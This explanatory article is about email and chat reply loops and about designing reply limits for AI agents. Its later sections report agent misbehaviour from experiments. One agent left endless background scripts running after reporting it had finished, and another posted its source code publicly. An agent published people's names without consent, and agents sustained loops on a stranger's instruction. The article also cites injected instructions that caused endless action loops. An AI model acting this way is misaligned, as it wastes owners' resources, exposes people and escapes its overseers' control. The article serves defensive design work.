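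The garden centre's helpdesk faces the same problem if a large customer sends 25 separate orders in one hour on a Monday and nothing more that day, while a supplier's responder is in a loop with the helpdesk and delivers a message every four minutes. The table assumes that the helpdesk refuses only messages above the limit:

| Limit | Customer's 25 orders | Supplier's loop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 an hour | 15 lost | Ends at the 11th message, after 40 minutes |
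| 20 an hour | 5 lost | Continues at 360 messages a day |
| 30 an hour | None lost | Continues at 360 messages a day |
| 60 in 12 hours | None lost | Ends at the 61st message, after 4 hours |

No hourly limit can both accept the orders and catch the loop, because it would have to be at least 25 for the orders and below 15 for the loop. A longer window works because the customer stops after an hour but the loop continues. However, the helpdesk then accepts 60 messages before it reacts, even if the loop is fast. Oracle similarly recommends a window of 8 to 24 hours because many messages in a short time can be reasonable. Oracle's default of 23 in 12 hours would still lose two of the orders.

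Exempting trusted correspondents is a common remedy, but it weakens the protection where traffic is heaviest. Putting an address on Zendesk's allowlist raises the limit tenfold, to 200 messages an hour, so Zendesk would catch only loops with gaps under 18 seconds. Atlassian's advice on exemptions is inconsistent. *Jira is not capturing all emails*, about a threshold so low that Jira dropped genuine comments, recommends either raising the threshold or exempting known domains. Atlassian's page on mail loops recommends only raising the threshold, and warns that a trusted domain can also cause a loop, because its staff may set up automatic replies when they go on holiday.

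### Stopping a loop that is already running

In July 2024 a company's Jira helpdesk and a customer's service desk began acknowledging each other's acknowledgements, each of which opened a new case. In *Mail response loop with customer service desk*, Schmidt (2024) describes stopping the exchange with an Outlook rule that marked the customer's messages as read so that Jira would not process them. This quickly silenced one side without requiring the customer to change anything. A fuller procedure has five steps.

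1. **Identify the pair.** Find out which address is sending the messages and which mailbox is answering them. The University of Michigan's *Fixing Email Loops in TeamDynamix*, written for the university's own helpdesk, starts from one of the unwanted tickets. Staff look up its number in the mail log, copy the identifier of the email that created it, and search the mailbox for that identifier. They then open the message to confirm that it is the right one.

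2. **Silence one side.** Stop automatic replies to that address, or switch off the whole responder if the address keeps changing. Zendesk's *How can I stop an email loop* suggests a rule that looks for a phrase from the company's own email template, tags any ticket that contains it and closes the ticket, along with a condition that stops notifications for tagged tickets. If the other system's replies quote the notification they answer, the rule works even when every message comes from a new address.

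3. **Hold and clear the queue.** Move the sender's incoming mail to a separate folder instead of deleting it. Michigan's filter keeps such messages out of the inbox and gives them the label "System Loop". Messages already in the queue may keep the loop going for a few minutes. Check outgoing mail as well, since any reply still waiting there can set off the other system when it leaves.

4. **Recover wanted mail.** Read through the held messages while automatic replies are still off. If 200 old acknowledgements go back into the inbox after someone switches the responder on again, they can start 200 new chains. Zendesk warns that staff may delete genuine emails along with the automatic ones during this review.

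5. **Fix the rule that failed.** Then remove the temporary filter, send one test message and check that the exchange stops.

Deleting mail at the second step is faster but makes the fourth step impossible. Oracle suggests adding the address to a list of senders whose mail the system discards, leaving it there for at least one run of the mail program, and then checking whether it belongs to a real customer. Any mail that customer sent in the meantime is lost, so moving the mail to a folder is better if the software allows it.

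The other side may also have lost mail. *Preventing e-mail loops with non-Zendesk Support Systems* (Paul, 2024) describes loops between Paul's employer and the ticketing systems of its resellers. These loops ended when a reseller's software blocked the company's address, so the reseller never received the answer to its original question. After a loop like this, someone has to ask the reseller to lift the block and then resend the answer.

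The right fix depends on why the loop got through. If the other system labels its messages, the responder needs to check for the label. If every message opened a new case, the reply limit must apply across cases. If a slow loop stayed under the limit, a longer window may catch it. Sometimes the fault lies entirely with the other system. An adviser who answered Paul had given up persuading the owners of such systems to add proper headers, and instead tagged the troublesome correspondent so that new requests from that address no longer triggered an acknowledgement. Another option was to withhold acknowledgements from messages that contain a phrase such as "your ticket has been received". This covers other helpdesks too, but a customer who quotes the phrase could also be denied an acknowledgement.

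One person who answered Schmidt likewise suggested replacing Jira's standard notification with a rule that leaves out the customer's service desk. Another suggested a threshold of 15 messages. Anyone who changes that threshold should check it after the next restart, because Maduro found that restarting Jira reset a customised value to 5. If a company had raised the limit to 30 for a busy supplier, Jira would start blocking the supplier's mail again after a restart for routine maintenance.

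## Reply loops recorded among AI agents

The responders in the earlier cases followed fixed rules, so a holiday program had no way to detect that it had sent the same notice 400 times. An AI agent processes the text of each message, so it could in principle detect that an exchange has become pointless and stop replying. In the recorded cases, agents sometimes stopped and sometimes carried on for days. Most of these exchanges took place in chat channels, where messages have no Auto-Submitted field.

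### The agents in the main study

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat and email accounts, a memory and a scheduler. Each agent had an owner and a virtual machine that ran around the clock and let it execute any command. Owners and agents talked mainly on the chat service Discord, and the agents answered routine email without asking anyone. Ash and Flux, the two agents in the looping tests, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

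Agents responded to incoming messages, but they also had a "heartbeat", which prompted them every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and "cron jobs", which ran tasks at set times. If an agent found nothing to do at a heartbeat, it returned a fixed code, which OpenClaw discarded without posting anything. Heartbeats and cron jobs often failed to run during the study, so much of the activity that looked autonomous depended on people restarting jobs or telling an agent to check its mail.

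### A false alarm

The looping tests grew out of a mistake. Some agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages and getting the agents to write more.

The gain of the agents' exchange was probably below 1. Each prompt started a short run of replies that would have died out, but the user kept sending new prompts. Message volume alone can't distinguish this from a real loop. Asking the people in the channel to stay quiet for a few minutes would have shown which it was, because a real loop continues without them.

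### Four attempts to cause a loop

The researchers then tried to produce a loop on purpose. The person giving the instructions was not the agents' owner.

| Attempt | Request | Duration | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash should check its files until nothing had changed | About 3 minutes | Ash reported that the files were stable |
| 2 | Ash should write the time of each check into a file and watch that file | No limit | Ash finished its part but left two scripts running |
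| 3 | Ash should compare recent projects with Flux | About 6 minutes | Flux ended the conversation |
| 4 | Ash and Flux should answer each other's posts | At least 9 days | The owner intervened |

The first request included a stopping condition, and Ash applied it. Ash found one recently changed file, which a scheduled job had updated, and waited longer between checks until it could report that nothing else had changed.

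The second request was a trap, because every check would change the file that Ash was supposed to watch. Ash avoided checking the file endlessly itself by writing two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, neither with an end condition. It then posted "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a version for more files. Scripts like these run without further replies from the model, so a limit on messages wouldn't stop them, and someone has to find them on the server and end them.

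In the third attempt, Flux mistook its own Discord posts, which were tagged with its user ID, for messages from a second copy of itself. It described itself as "the same agent in two session contexts" and began posting its source code in public to compare with the other copy's. Ash correctly explained the mistake but did nothing to stop it. A rule to ignore messages from its own user ID would have prevented the error. The RIPE NCC's responder made a similar error when it answered its own notice, but Flux, unlike that responder, worked out what was wrong and stopped without help.

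Only the fourth attempt produced a lasting reply loop. The researcher told each agent to answer every post by the other with its opinion and a further question. These instructions gave the exchange a gain of 1, since every post required a reply. The exchange began with a question about how agents might coordinate. Over the following days, the agents designed a coordination protocol and saved it as a "skill", a set of instructions for later use. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely, which could continue the exchange even if a notification went missing.

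The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Shapira and colleagues give that figure as a running total, so the final one may be higher. At about 6,700 tokens a day, and assuming an average post took 200 tokens, the agents together wrote about 33 posts a day, and each received one roughly every 86 minutes. That steady pace would not have triggered Oracle's default limit, which applies only to gaps shorter than about 31 minutes. The real posts may have come in bursts, which might have triggered it.

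Shapira and colleagues conclude that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing resources. That seems too strong for the first, in which Ash finished a task in three minutes. Even the fourth used only about as many tokens as 45,000 words of English, over more than a week. The more serious finding is that someone who didn't own the agents could start the exchange with one instruction, and that it ended only when the owner stepped in.

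The content of the loop may also have made it harder to recognise than a loop of 477 identical holiday notices. An owner who checked on the fifth day would have found two agents developing a protocol, which could have looked like useful work even though nobody had asked for it.

### When an agent announces that it has finished

Another test in the same study shows why an agent's decision to stop replying may have no effect. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, rejected each remedy as inadequate and eventually demanded that Ash leave the Discord server. Ash agreed and announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but it replied again whenever someone new addressed it. This went on for over an hour, until the owner told Ash it could stay.

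OpenClaw gave Ash no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. Ash could announce that it had finished, but the next message still triggered it. People kept this exchange going, so it wasn't a reply loop. But each announcement was a new post, and an agent instructed to answer every message would have replied to each one.

### Overnight conversations at Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar case in an experiment that wasn't designed to produce it. AI agents ran a small shop in the company's offices with help from people, and an agent called Claudius handled the sales. In the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets for Claudius and approve its financial decisions. Claudius had to report to Cash in a channel for agents on Slack, a workplace chat service. Both agents used the same Claude model.

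Staff sometimes came in to find that the two agents had been chatting all night. They had gone from discussing revenue to congratulating each other and writing about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement". Claudius called this the ultimate final recognition, offered "the ultimate final response and conclusion", and then listed the achievements again. Both agents kept declaring the matter closed, but their messages gave each other something to answer.

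The duty to report probably started these conversations, and the exchange of praise seems to have prolonged them. Their length is uncertain. The agents gave a figure of 12 hours and 47 minutes, but in the same messages they claimed an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Anthropic gives no count of messages and doesn't explain how any particular night's conversation ended, but it reports that "more aggressive prompting" eventually solved the problem.

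The agents ran on the same model, which may have contributed. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher recalls setting up open-ended conversations between many copies of Claude. Almost all the conversations moved quickly to consciousness and philosophy, then to "spirals of gratitude", and finally to a state the researcher calls spiritual bliss. This tendency could prolong an exchange, but those copies had no shop to run, so their conversations don't show how often it would do so in ordinary work.

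### A start-up staffed by agents

The clearest case from everyday operation involves five AI agents at HurumoAI, a company that the journalist Evan Ratliff created in 2025 as a journalistic experiment. Ratliff describes it in a Scientific American interview, *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*. He filled every post except his own with an agent, and the agents could use email, Slack and the telephone. The loops were a nuisance he hadn't planned.

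In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff explains that his AI agents at first did nothing until an email, a Slack message or a calendar alert triggered them. Once he had set up those triggers, the agents also triggered each other. One would mention a weekend hike, another would reply that it loved the trail, and a third would respond to that. Ratliff says such conversations could go on for hours and, as far as he could tell, would continue until his account on the Lindy AI platform ran out of credits.

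The trade publication R&D World reports that in one of these episodes, Ratliff joked about a company offsite and the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using up $30 in credits. That averages about one message every 48 seconds, at a cost of about 20 cents each.

The rate suggests a gain near 1. If each of the five agents had answered every post by the other four, each message would have produced four more, and the total would have passed 150 in the fourth round. Either the agents left many posts unanswered, or something in the platform slowed them down.

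R&D World reports that Ratliff shut the agents down, whereas he says that such conversations generally last until the credits run out. If some did end that way, the credits worked like the prepaid balance described earlier. Ratliff later instructed the agents to contribute to a given conversation only once or twice. He found this an improvement, but it depends on each agent following the instruction.

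On telephone calls, an agent sometimes claimed to have another meeting and hung up when Ratliff raised an awkward subject, such as replacing the chief executive. He suspected that the model was imitating something people do. Unlike Ash's farewells in a chat channel, hanging up ended the exchange, because the other party could no longer answer.

Ratliff also questions what outsiders can learn from experiments like Anthropic's shop. Models respond to very small changes in their instructions, and Anthropic hasn't published the full instructions it gave its agents. A single phrase encouraging philosophical talk could be enough to cause it. Ratliff's own agents, instructed to work at a start-up, kept to business in conversations of up to an hour. An hour is much shorter than a night, so they might still have drifted later. His objection also applies more to what agents talk about than to how long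 they talk, since his agents had trouble stopping too.

### Software faults and unsolicited mail

Some apparent AI loops may come from the software around the model. In *Bug Loop with Gemini Model*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that a Gemini model kept replying to its own messages without new input, which quickly increased the cost. Two other users reported the same fault in an agent that operates a web browser. Google passed the matter to its internal teams. The complaint resembles Flux's confusion over its own posts, but the users did not say how many messages the model sent or what caused the fault.

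A bot named after an AI product may get into a loop without a model taking part. A Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage describes a bot called gemini-cli that added and removed the same label about 4,600 times. One commenter traced the loop to two conflicting scripts.

AI Village, a long-running public experiment, gives agents many opportunities for reply loops. The agents share a group chat, have email and pursue goals such as setting up online shops. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the experiment began with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 working eight hours a day. The daily stop would interrupt a runaway conversation, though the agents might resume it the next day.

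The Village's agents also write to people outside the project. The programmer Simon Willison gives an example in which one of them, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, thanked an organisation called The Carpentries for its open training. The subject line ended with "(no reply needed)". A person or another AI agent could understand this and not reply, but an ordinary holiday responder doesn't look for those words, so it would answer unless the message also carried a mark it recognised. The agent might then thank the responder for its notice. Willison's example includes no such replies, but it shows how an agent can start an exchange that the recipient didn't request.

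### How often agents fail to stop

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI agents fall into reply loops. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, not to estimate their frequency. One of their four attempts became a lasting conversation, but the attempts don't give a usable rate because each used a different request and the last request practically required a loop. The accounts from Project Vend and HurumoAI describe memorable incidents without giving the total number of conversations.

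In 2025, researchers at UC Berkeley published MAST, a classification of failures in systems made up of several AI agents. It includes failures related to reply loops, such as repeating steps without making progress and failing to recognise that a task is complete. Shapira and colleagues note that the Berkeley researchers found circular exchanges and escalating token waste across seven such systems.

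*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to agents that carry out investigations using software tools. It lists these rates:

| Failure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Repeating earlier steps without progress | 15.7% |
| Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| Stopping before the task is complete | 6.2% |

These figures are presumably shares of all the failures found, not of all runs, because the same study found repetition in more than half of one model's runs. If so, agents failed to recognise the end twice as often as they stopped too early.

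Repetition was a poor sign of trouble. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so an alarm that treated every repeated step as a loop would have gone off more often in successful runs. The study suggests that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem. Repetition also varied by model, with 86 instances for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash.

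None of this is direct evidence of reply loops. An agent can repeat a step, such as running the same search three times, without any other agent having to reply. Two agents can also keep a conversation going while producing new material, as Ash and Flux did for nine days.

Bug reports show that developers encounter the problem outside experiments. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies resolved issues from open-source projects and separates two faults that users might both call a loop. In an "infinite execution loop", the agents have no valid condition for stopping. In a "termination failure", the condition has been met but the program continues. For example, a user of AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems, reported that ending the conversation at the receiving agent didn't end the program. Adding a stopping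 rule won't fix a termination failure, because the program already has one and doesn't act on it.

Both faults belong to a group that accounts for 22% of the issues. The group also includes programs that stop too soon and failed handovers between agents, so loops alone must account for less. Even an exact share would reflect what developers report and fix, not how often a running agent gets stuck.

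Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and others in which malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input caused endless loops of actions more than 80% of the time. This result indicates how vulnerable the tested agents were to an attacker, but not how often two honest agents would trap each other in a loop.

Research on conversations between agents has mostly used controlled tasks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines discussions over several rounds that ended in a wrong answer, and calls for testing its classification on agents in more open-ended, real settings. A study of reply loops would also have to include conversations that ended normally, so that researchers could calculate how often loops occur. It would need to be repeated as models change. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* and Project Vend ran on models that have since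 been replaced, and newer models may be better at ending a conversation or more willing to continue one.

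## Setting reply limits for AI agents on email and chat

An AI agent needs most of the same defences as a holiday responder. But it also has to answer the same person many times, often works on several channels, and sometimes has good reason to write to another program. Its builder has to decide who can trigger a reply, whether to label replies as automatic, how many to allow, what resets the count, and when to stop all sending and alert the owner.

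These rules belong in ordinary code outside the model's control. Shapira and colleagues let the agents in the nine-day loop edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, so an agent could have deleted a limit written there. Incoming messages can also steer a model, so Nylas, which sells email accounts for agents, advises builders to put Moore's rules in code rather than in the prompt, where a specially written header could override them.

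### Who may trigger a reply

For email, the five checks for holiday responders are a good start. They should run before the model processes the message, because otherwise a holiday notice reaches the agent in the same way as a customer's email. Nylas cites studies of unsolicited sales email in which automatic replies made up around 8 to 15% of responses during holiday periods.

A builder can't assume that the platform runs these checks. Cloudflare's *Email Handling*, a guide for developers whose agents run on Cloudflare's servers, describes a function that recognises automatic replies by their headers, but the agent's own code has to call it. The guide's basic example doesn't call it and answers every message with "Thanks for your email!" Two agents built from that example would keep replying to each other until some other limit stopped them.

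An agent can read an automatic message without answering it, just as a helpdesk can open a case without sending an acknowledgment. If Ana's agent receives Ben's holiday notice, it can note when Ben returns and save its question until then.

An agent sometimes needs to answer automatic mail. Nylas describes two agents, each with its own address, that email each other in an agreed format. A rule against answering any automatic mail would block this, so the builder can list such partners and have the agent answer automatic mail only from them. Moore also allows a personal responder to answer only known correspondents. That would suit an agent that manages Ana's private mailbox, but not a shop's support agent, because new customers write to it every day.

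An agent also needs checks to avoid answering itself or answering the same message twice. Nylas's service sends the same kind of notification for sent and received messages, so an agent has to filter out its own address or it may reply to itself. The service can also deliver a notification more than once, and each copy may produce a reply. If two agents both answer every message twice, the gain rises from 1 to 2 and the number of messages doubles every round. Nylas recommends recording each message's identifier for at least 24 hours and locking the conversation while the agent replies.

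If an agent supplies a key with a message, Nylas also won't send another message with the same key for an hour. Nylas suggests computing the key from the incoming message's identifier. But an example in Nylas' *Set policies on an AI agent inbox* creates a random key for every attempt, so a second attempt at the same reply would go out.

Moore wrote for email and hadn't considered instant messaging. Chat platforms have their own way to identify programs, and OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* lists the signs that OpenClaw, the software behind Ash and Flux, relies on:

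| Platform | Sign that a program sent the message |
|---|---|
| Discord | A "bot" mark on the author |
| Slack | A bot identifier |
| Google Chat | Sender type "BOT" |
| Feishu | Sender type "bot" |
| Mattermost | A mark that the server sets |
| Telegram | A "bot" mark, missing if the bot posts in the name of a channel or group |
| Matrix | A list of bot accounts that the operator maintains |

On most of these platforms the mark comes with the account, so builders can't forget to add it, as they can with the Auto-Submitted header. But an agent that uses a person's account has no such mark. OpenClaw's *Groups* explains that WhatsApp has no bot user for OpenClaw, which works through its owner's account. Other agents in the group can't tell its messages from the owner's.

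The strictest setting ignores every message from an account marked as a bot. It would have prevented the nine-day loop, but also any useful cooperation between Ash and Flux. On Discord, Slack and Mattermost, OpenClaw accepts other bots' messages unless the operator turns this off, but still applies its usual rules about who may trigger a reply.

One of those rules is that an agent in a group replies only to messages that mention it. This resembles the email test for the recipient's own address, and it would probably have cut short the chatter about weekend hikes at HurumoAI. But on Discord, Slack, Telegram, WhatsApp and three other services, OpenClaw counts a reply to a bot's message as a mention of that bot. If Ana's agent mentions Ben's agent once, and Ben's agent answers with the platform's reply function, that answer counts as a mention of Ana's agent. Ana's agent then replies in the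 same way, and the two can continue without naming each other again. A builder can prevent this by counting a reply as a mention only if a person sent it.

An agent also needs a way to stay silent. By default, OpenClaw posts the model's final text to the group, so even a farewell becomes another message to answer. In a different mode, the agent must call a messaging tool to post, and OpenClaw keeps all other text private. If Ash had worked in that mode and written "I'm done responding" without calling the tool, nobody in the channel would have received it.

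### Whether to label an agent's mail as automatic

People disagree about whether an agent's email should carry the Auto-Submitted label. Under Moore's rule, a reply that no person approved should be marked "auto-replied", even when the agent writes on somebody's behalf. Without the label, the agent depends on its own reply limits and the other side's to prevent a loop.

The opposing view is that email an agent writes for a person is that person's correspondence, and other systems should treat it as personal. Suppose Ana's agent orders seeds from a supplier whose ServiceNow helpdesk, by default, ignores mail labelled "auto-replied". The agent's first email starts a conversation, so its correct label is "auto-generated" and the helpdesk accepts it. When the supplier asks which variety she wants, the agent's answer is labelled "auto-replied", so the helpdesk ignores it and Ana's order stalls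 without either side knowing why.

Developers of Django, a framework for building websites, had a similar dispute over labelling all mail from Django sites by default. In *Add RFC 3834 Auto-Submitted header to emails by default*, one developer doubted that "auto-generated" suited the wide variety of programs people build with Django. The same developer also objected that most commercial email services restrict the headers a customer may add. Some reportedly remove a forbidden header silently, while others reject the whole message.

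The boundary between personal and automatic messages was already unclear in the 1990s. An IETF draft on the label gave the example of a program that sends a notice whenever a person changes a file. The draft treats the notice as that person's message if it goes out in their name, and as automatic otherwise. It adds that the boundary can't always be defined exactly. By analogy, an email that Ana tells her agent to send might count as hers. The analogy is weaker for a reply that the agent writes overnight to a message she hasn't read.

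An IETF mailing list on structured email discussed agents in August 2025. Sobieski, quoted in *Re*, suggested new fields called From-Agent and To-Agent for an agent that shares a person's address. Levine disagreed in *Re*, arguing that a capable agent could sort the mail without special marks. In his example, one person's agent writes to another's, which replies and files the message under "Already Handled". Filing would keep the owners' inboxes tidy but wouldn't stop the agents from answering each other. In a later message, also titled *Re*, Levine supported using the existing Sender field for the assistant and From for the person, so that the recipient can choose whom to answer.

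Two Google engineers have since proposed a more detailed mark. *Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026) defines an "Agent-of" field, which contains the email address of the person responsible for the agent, and an "Agent-attribution" field, which describes more complicated arrangements in a form software can read. If one agent creates another, the new agent should carry the same person's details. The sender should sign both fields with DKIM, a digital signature for email, and the recipient must verify the signature before relying on them.

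This would separate two facts that Auto-Submitted combines, that a program wrote the message and that other programs shouldn't answer it. It would also give the victim of a loop somebody to contact. But Chuang and Gustafsson include no rule about when to reply and don't mention Auto-Submitted. Their document is an individual proposal for an experiment, and it expires on 21 December 2026 unless they renew it.

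Email services for agents leave much of the choice to the builder. Cloudflare accepts the Auto-Submitted header on outgoing mail with the value "auto-generated", "auto-replied" or "auto-notified", but neither its basic example for agents nor Nylas's sample code for replies sets the header.

The most workable rule is for the agent to label a message as automatic unless a person approved it before it was sent. If Ana reads a draft and presses "send", the message needs no label. If a correspondent's system discards labelled mail, the builder can leave the label off for that address and use Microsoft's X-Auto-Response-Suppress field instead. This field is a request to other programs not to reply, and it doesn't mark the message as automatic. Many responders don't check it, so the agent needs a lower reply limit for that address than for others.

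### Budgets for an agent that has to answer often

Like a helpdesk, an agent can't use Moore's limit of one notice a week. If Carla asks to move a delivery, chooses one of the times the agent offers and then asks about the price, she needs three replies in one afternoon.

Nylas's sample code lets an agent send three messages in one conversation within five minutes, then hands the conversation to a person instead of sending a fourth. By the earlier formula, this catches a steady loop if the agent's messages are less than 100 seconds apart. The limit is sensible against fast loops, but it fails if every reply starts a new conversation, as does a helpdesk's rule of one acknowledgement per case. A user of the customer-service product PureCloud reported such a loop in *Mechanism to tackle responder's "Out of Office" reply infinite loop*. An agent therefore also needs a limit on messages to each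 address across all conversations.

OpenClaw's pair guard limits how many messages two bots can exchange in a chat. By default, a pair may exchange 20 messages, counting both directions together, within a sliding 60-second window. If they exceed that, OpenClaw ignores messages between them for the next 60 seconds. Each pair has a separate count in each chat, and messages from people don't affect the count. Operators can change the message limit, the length of the window and how long messages are ignored.

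If two bots take turns posting, with one message every two seconds, their 21st message arrives 40 seconds after the first and OpenClaw's guard drops it. When messages are evenly spaced, the guard catches a loop only if the gaps are shorter than 3 seconds (60 / 20). OpenClaw acknowledges that slower exchanges can continue.

The nine-day loop between Ash and Flux was far slower. It used about 60,000 tokens, and the number of messages depends on how long each one was:

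| Assumed length of a message | Messages in nine days | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 200 | 65 minutes |
| 30 tokens | 2,000 | 6.5 minutes |

At 300 tokens a message, the average gap between messages was about 1,300 times too long to trigger the guard. At 30 tokens, or a sentence or two, it was about 130 times too long. If the agents had sent a message every three seconds for nine days, they would have sent 259,200 messages averaging less than a quarter of a token each.

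The messages may have come in bursts, but only a burst of at least 21 within a minute would have triggered the guard. To reach that rate, each agent would have had to process the other's post and write a new one in about three seconds, many times in a row, which is unlikely when the posts contain long opinions and further questions.

A longer window works much better. If the guard allowed 20 messages a day instead of 20 a minute, it would catch loops with gaps of up to 72 minutes between messages. The nine-day loop would have exceeded this limit at its 21st message, after about 22 hours if its messages averaged 300 tokens, or just over two hours if they averaged 30. If two bots needed more than 20 messages a day for real work, their operator could raise the limit for the channel they use.

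### When a scheduled check restarts the exchange

When both agents only send replies, dropping one message ends the loop, because neither agent then has anything to answer. Jira's 15-minute block works this way. The guard's short cooldown therefore does no harm in such a loop.

An agent with a scheduled check can start again without a new message. Suppose two OpenClaw agents reply to each other every two seconds, and one of them has a heartbeat every 30 minutes that tells it to look for unanswered messages:

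1. The agents exchange 20 messages in 38 seconds. The guard drops the 21st two seconds later.
2. The cooldown ends a minute after that. Nothing happens, because neither agent has received a message.
3. At the next heartbeat, the agent finds the dropped message in the channel and answers it. The other agent replies, and they exchange another 20 messages.

With 48 heartbeats a day, the pair can send 960 messages daily even though the guard works every time. A bot may still see the dropped message, because OpenClaw can keep another bot's messages visible as background even when they can't trigger a reply. Flux's scheduled job could have restarted the nine-day loop in the same way.

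The same thing can happen on email. AgentMail, another email service for agents, describes a simple agent that repeatedly finds a conversation that needs a reply and answers it. If a rate limit blocks the reply, the conversation looks the same as one the agent hasn't answered yet.

When a conversation reaches its reply limit, the program has to mark it as stopped, because a longer cooldown only delays the loop's restart. Every part of the program that can send a message, including heartbeats, scheduled jobs and retries, has to check for that mark first. The mark should stay until the owner removes it, and nobody else should be able to remove it.

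### A counter that only a person resets

The number of messages agents have sent since a person last wrote is a better sign of a loop than how fast they send them. An agent can keep a counter for each conversation, add one whenever it sends a message, and reset it to zero when a person writes. When the counter reaches a set limit, the agent stops and checks with its owner.

The agent keeps this counter itself, so it works whatever the other side does. Palme's counter travelled inside the messages and needed every responder to maintain it. With a limit of 5 on each side, the nine-day loop would have ended after 10 messages, however far apart they were sent.

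The next table applies this counter and three of the limits already described to the nine-day loop and to the HurumoAI agents' chat about an offsite, which ran to more than 150 messages in two hours. The calculations assume that messages came at an even pace, that each agent sent an equal share and that no person sent another message. They leave out scheduled restarts.

| Limit | Nine-day loop, 300 tokens a message | Nine-day loop, 30 tokens a message | HurumoAI's offsite chat |
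|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's default, 20 per pair in 60 seconds | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Nylas's example, 3 per conversation in 5 minutes | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Nylas's example, 200 per agent per day | Continues | Continues | Ends after about 13 hours |
| 5 per agent since a person last wrote | Ends after about 11 hours | Ends after about 1 hour | Ends after about 20 minutes |

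It is hard to tell when a person has written. On chat, the platform's bot mark is enough in most cases. On email, unlabelled messages from an Outlook rule look as if a person wrote them, so each one would reset the counter. Cloudflare lets an agent sign its outgoing mail and check the signature on replies, but this only confirms that a reply belongs to the conversation. An automatic reply that preserves the signed headers would also pass.

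An AI support agent can have two reply limits. It can send perhaps 5 replies after the last message that appears to come from a person, and perhaps 20 after a member of staff last looked at the conversation. A customer who needs a 21st reply then gets it from a member of staff, whose help they may have needed sooner.

For an agent with a single owner, only the owner should be able to reset the counter once it reaches its limit. A stranger gave Ash and Flux the instructions that started their loop, and another message from that stranger shouldn't let the agents continue.

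Cloudflare already applies a related limit to email. When it first let programs on its servers reply to messages, Cloudflare (2025) required the incoming message to pass DMARC, a check on whether the domain in the From address is genuine. It allowed only one reply to each message, and only to the sender. It also blocked replies if the References field, which lists the earlier messages in a conversation, had more than 100 entries. Cloudflare's *Limits* still lists this 100-entry limit and says that it reduces reply loops.

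Ordinary mail programs add an entry to References with each reply, so this counter works without special cooperation from them. If Carla starts a conversation with an agent and both sides keep the full list, the agent can send 51 replies. Her next message then has 102 entries, and Cloudflare refuses to answer it. The limit is high, a person's messages don't reset the count, and a correspondent that starts a new conversation each time never reaches the limit.

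Two companies whose agents regularly deal with each other could revive Palme's counter without a new standard. Moore's standard reserves parameters that begin with "x-" for experiments between consenting parties, so the companies could agree to have their agents count turns in the header, as in "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied; x-turn=4", and stop at 10. Other responders must still recognise the label but may ignore the parameter.

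When several agents in a group discuss one incoming message, OpenClaw also limits them to 4 rounds, counting the first, and 32 turns in total. Five agents can take 20 turns before reaching the round limit, while ten agents reach the turn limit early in the fourth round. The discussion ends sooner if every agent passes. One turn can produce several messages, so a discussion may add more than 32 messages to the channel. These limits apply to agents that OpenClaw coordinates, not to bots that post from outside.

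### Reworded text, new channels and rings

Some loop detectors look for repetition. The helpdesk program BoldDesk checks headers such as Auto-Submitted, looks for patterns typical of automated exchanges, and suspends suspicious messages until staff review them. Looking for repetition suits programs that send fixed text. A language model can phrase the same thank-you many ways, so comparing texts could miss a loop like Ash and Flux's, whereas a count of messages doesn't depend on wording.

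OpenClaw's guard keeps a separate count for each chat, so two agents that move from one Discord channel to another start again at zero. On Telegram, OpenClaw partly solves this by keeping one count for all the topics in a group. The guard no longer applies if the conversation moves from Discord to email. If the builder knows that a Discord account and an email address belong to the same agent, one limit should cover both. Sending every message through a single function, as Nylas recommends for email, helps because that function can count messages on every channel.

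A limit on messages between any two agents is less effective when three agents form a ring. Suppose A writes only to B, B only to C, and C only to A. Each pair exchanges only a third of the messages, so the ring reaches OpenClaw's default limit only if messages follow each other less than a second apart. In a larger ring, each pair's share is even smaller.

A reply limit can stop a ring of agents in one channel, where each agent's message triggers the next agent, if each agent counts every message it has sent in the conversation since a person last wrote, whoever triggered it. With a limit of 5, three agents send at most 15 messages before the ring stops. If only one of them has a counter, the ring still ends when that agent reaches its limit.

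If agent A emails agent B, B messages agent C on Slack, and C messages A on Discord, A receives messages in one conversation and sends them in another, so A's program has to record which incoming message caused each outgoing one and carry the reply count from one conversation to the other. Even that record may break if one of the messages starts a new task.

### A total cap and an alert to the owner

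A cap on the total number of messages an agent sends catches loops that the other counts miss. Nylas lets a customer set a daily limit for each agent's account and enforces it on its own servers, so a fault in the agent can't affect it. Its example allows 200 messages a day. Without this limit, an agent can send up to the maximum in the customer's billing plan, which is usually far more than one agent needs.

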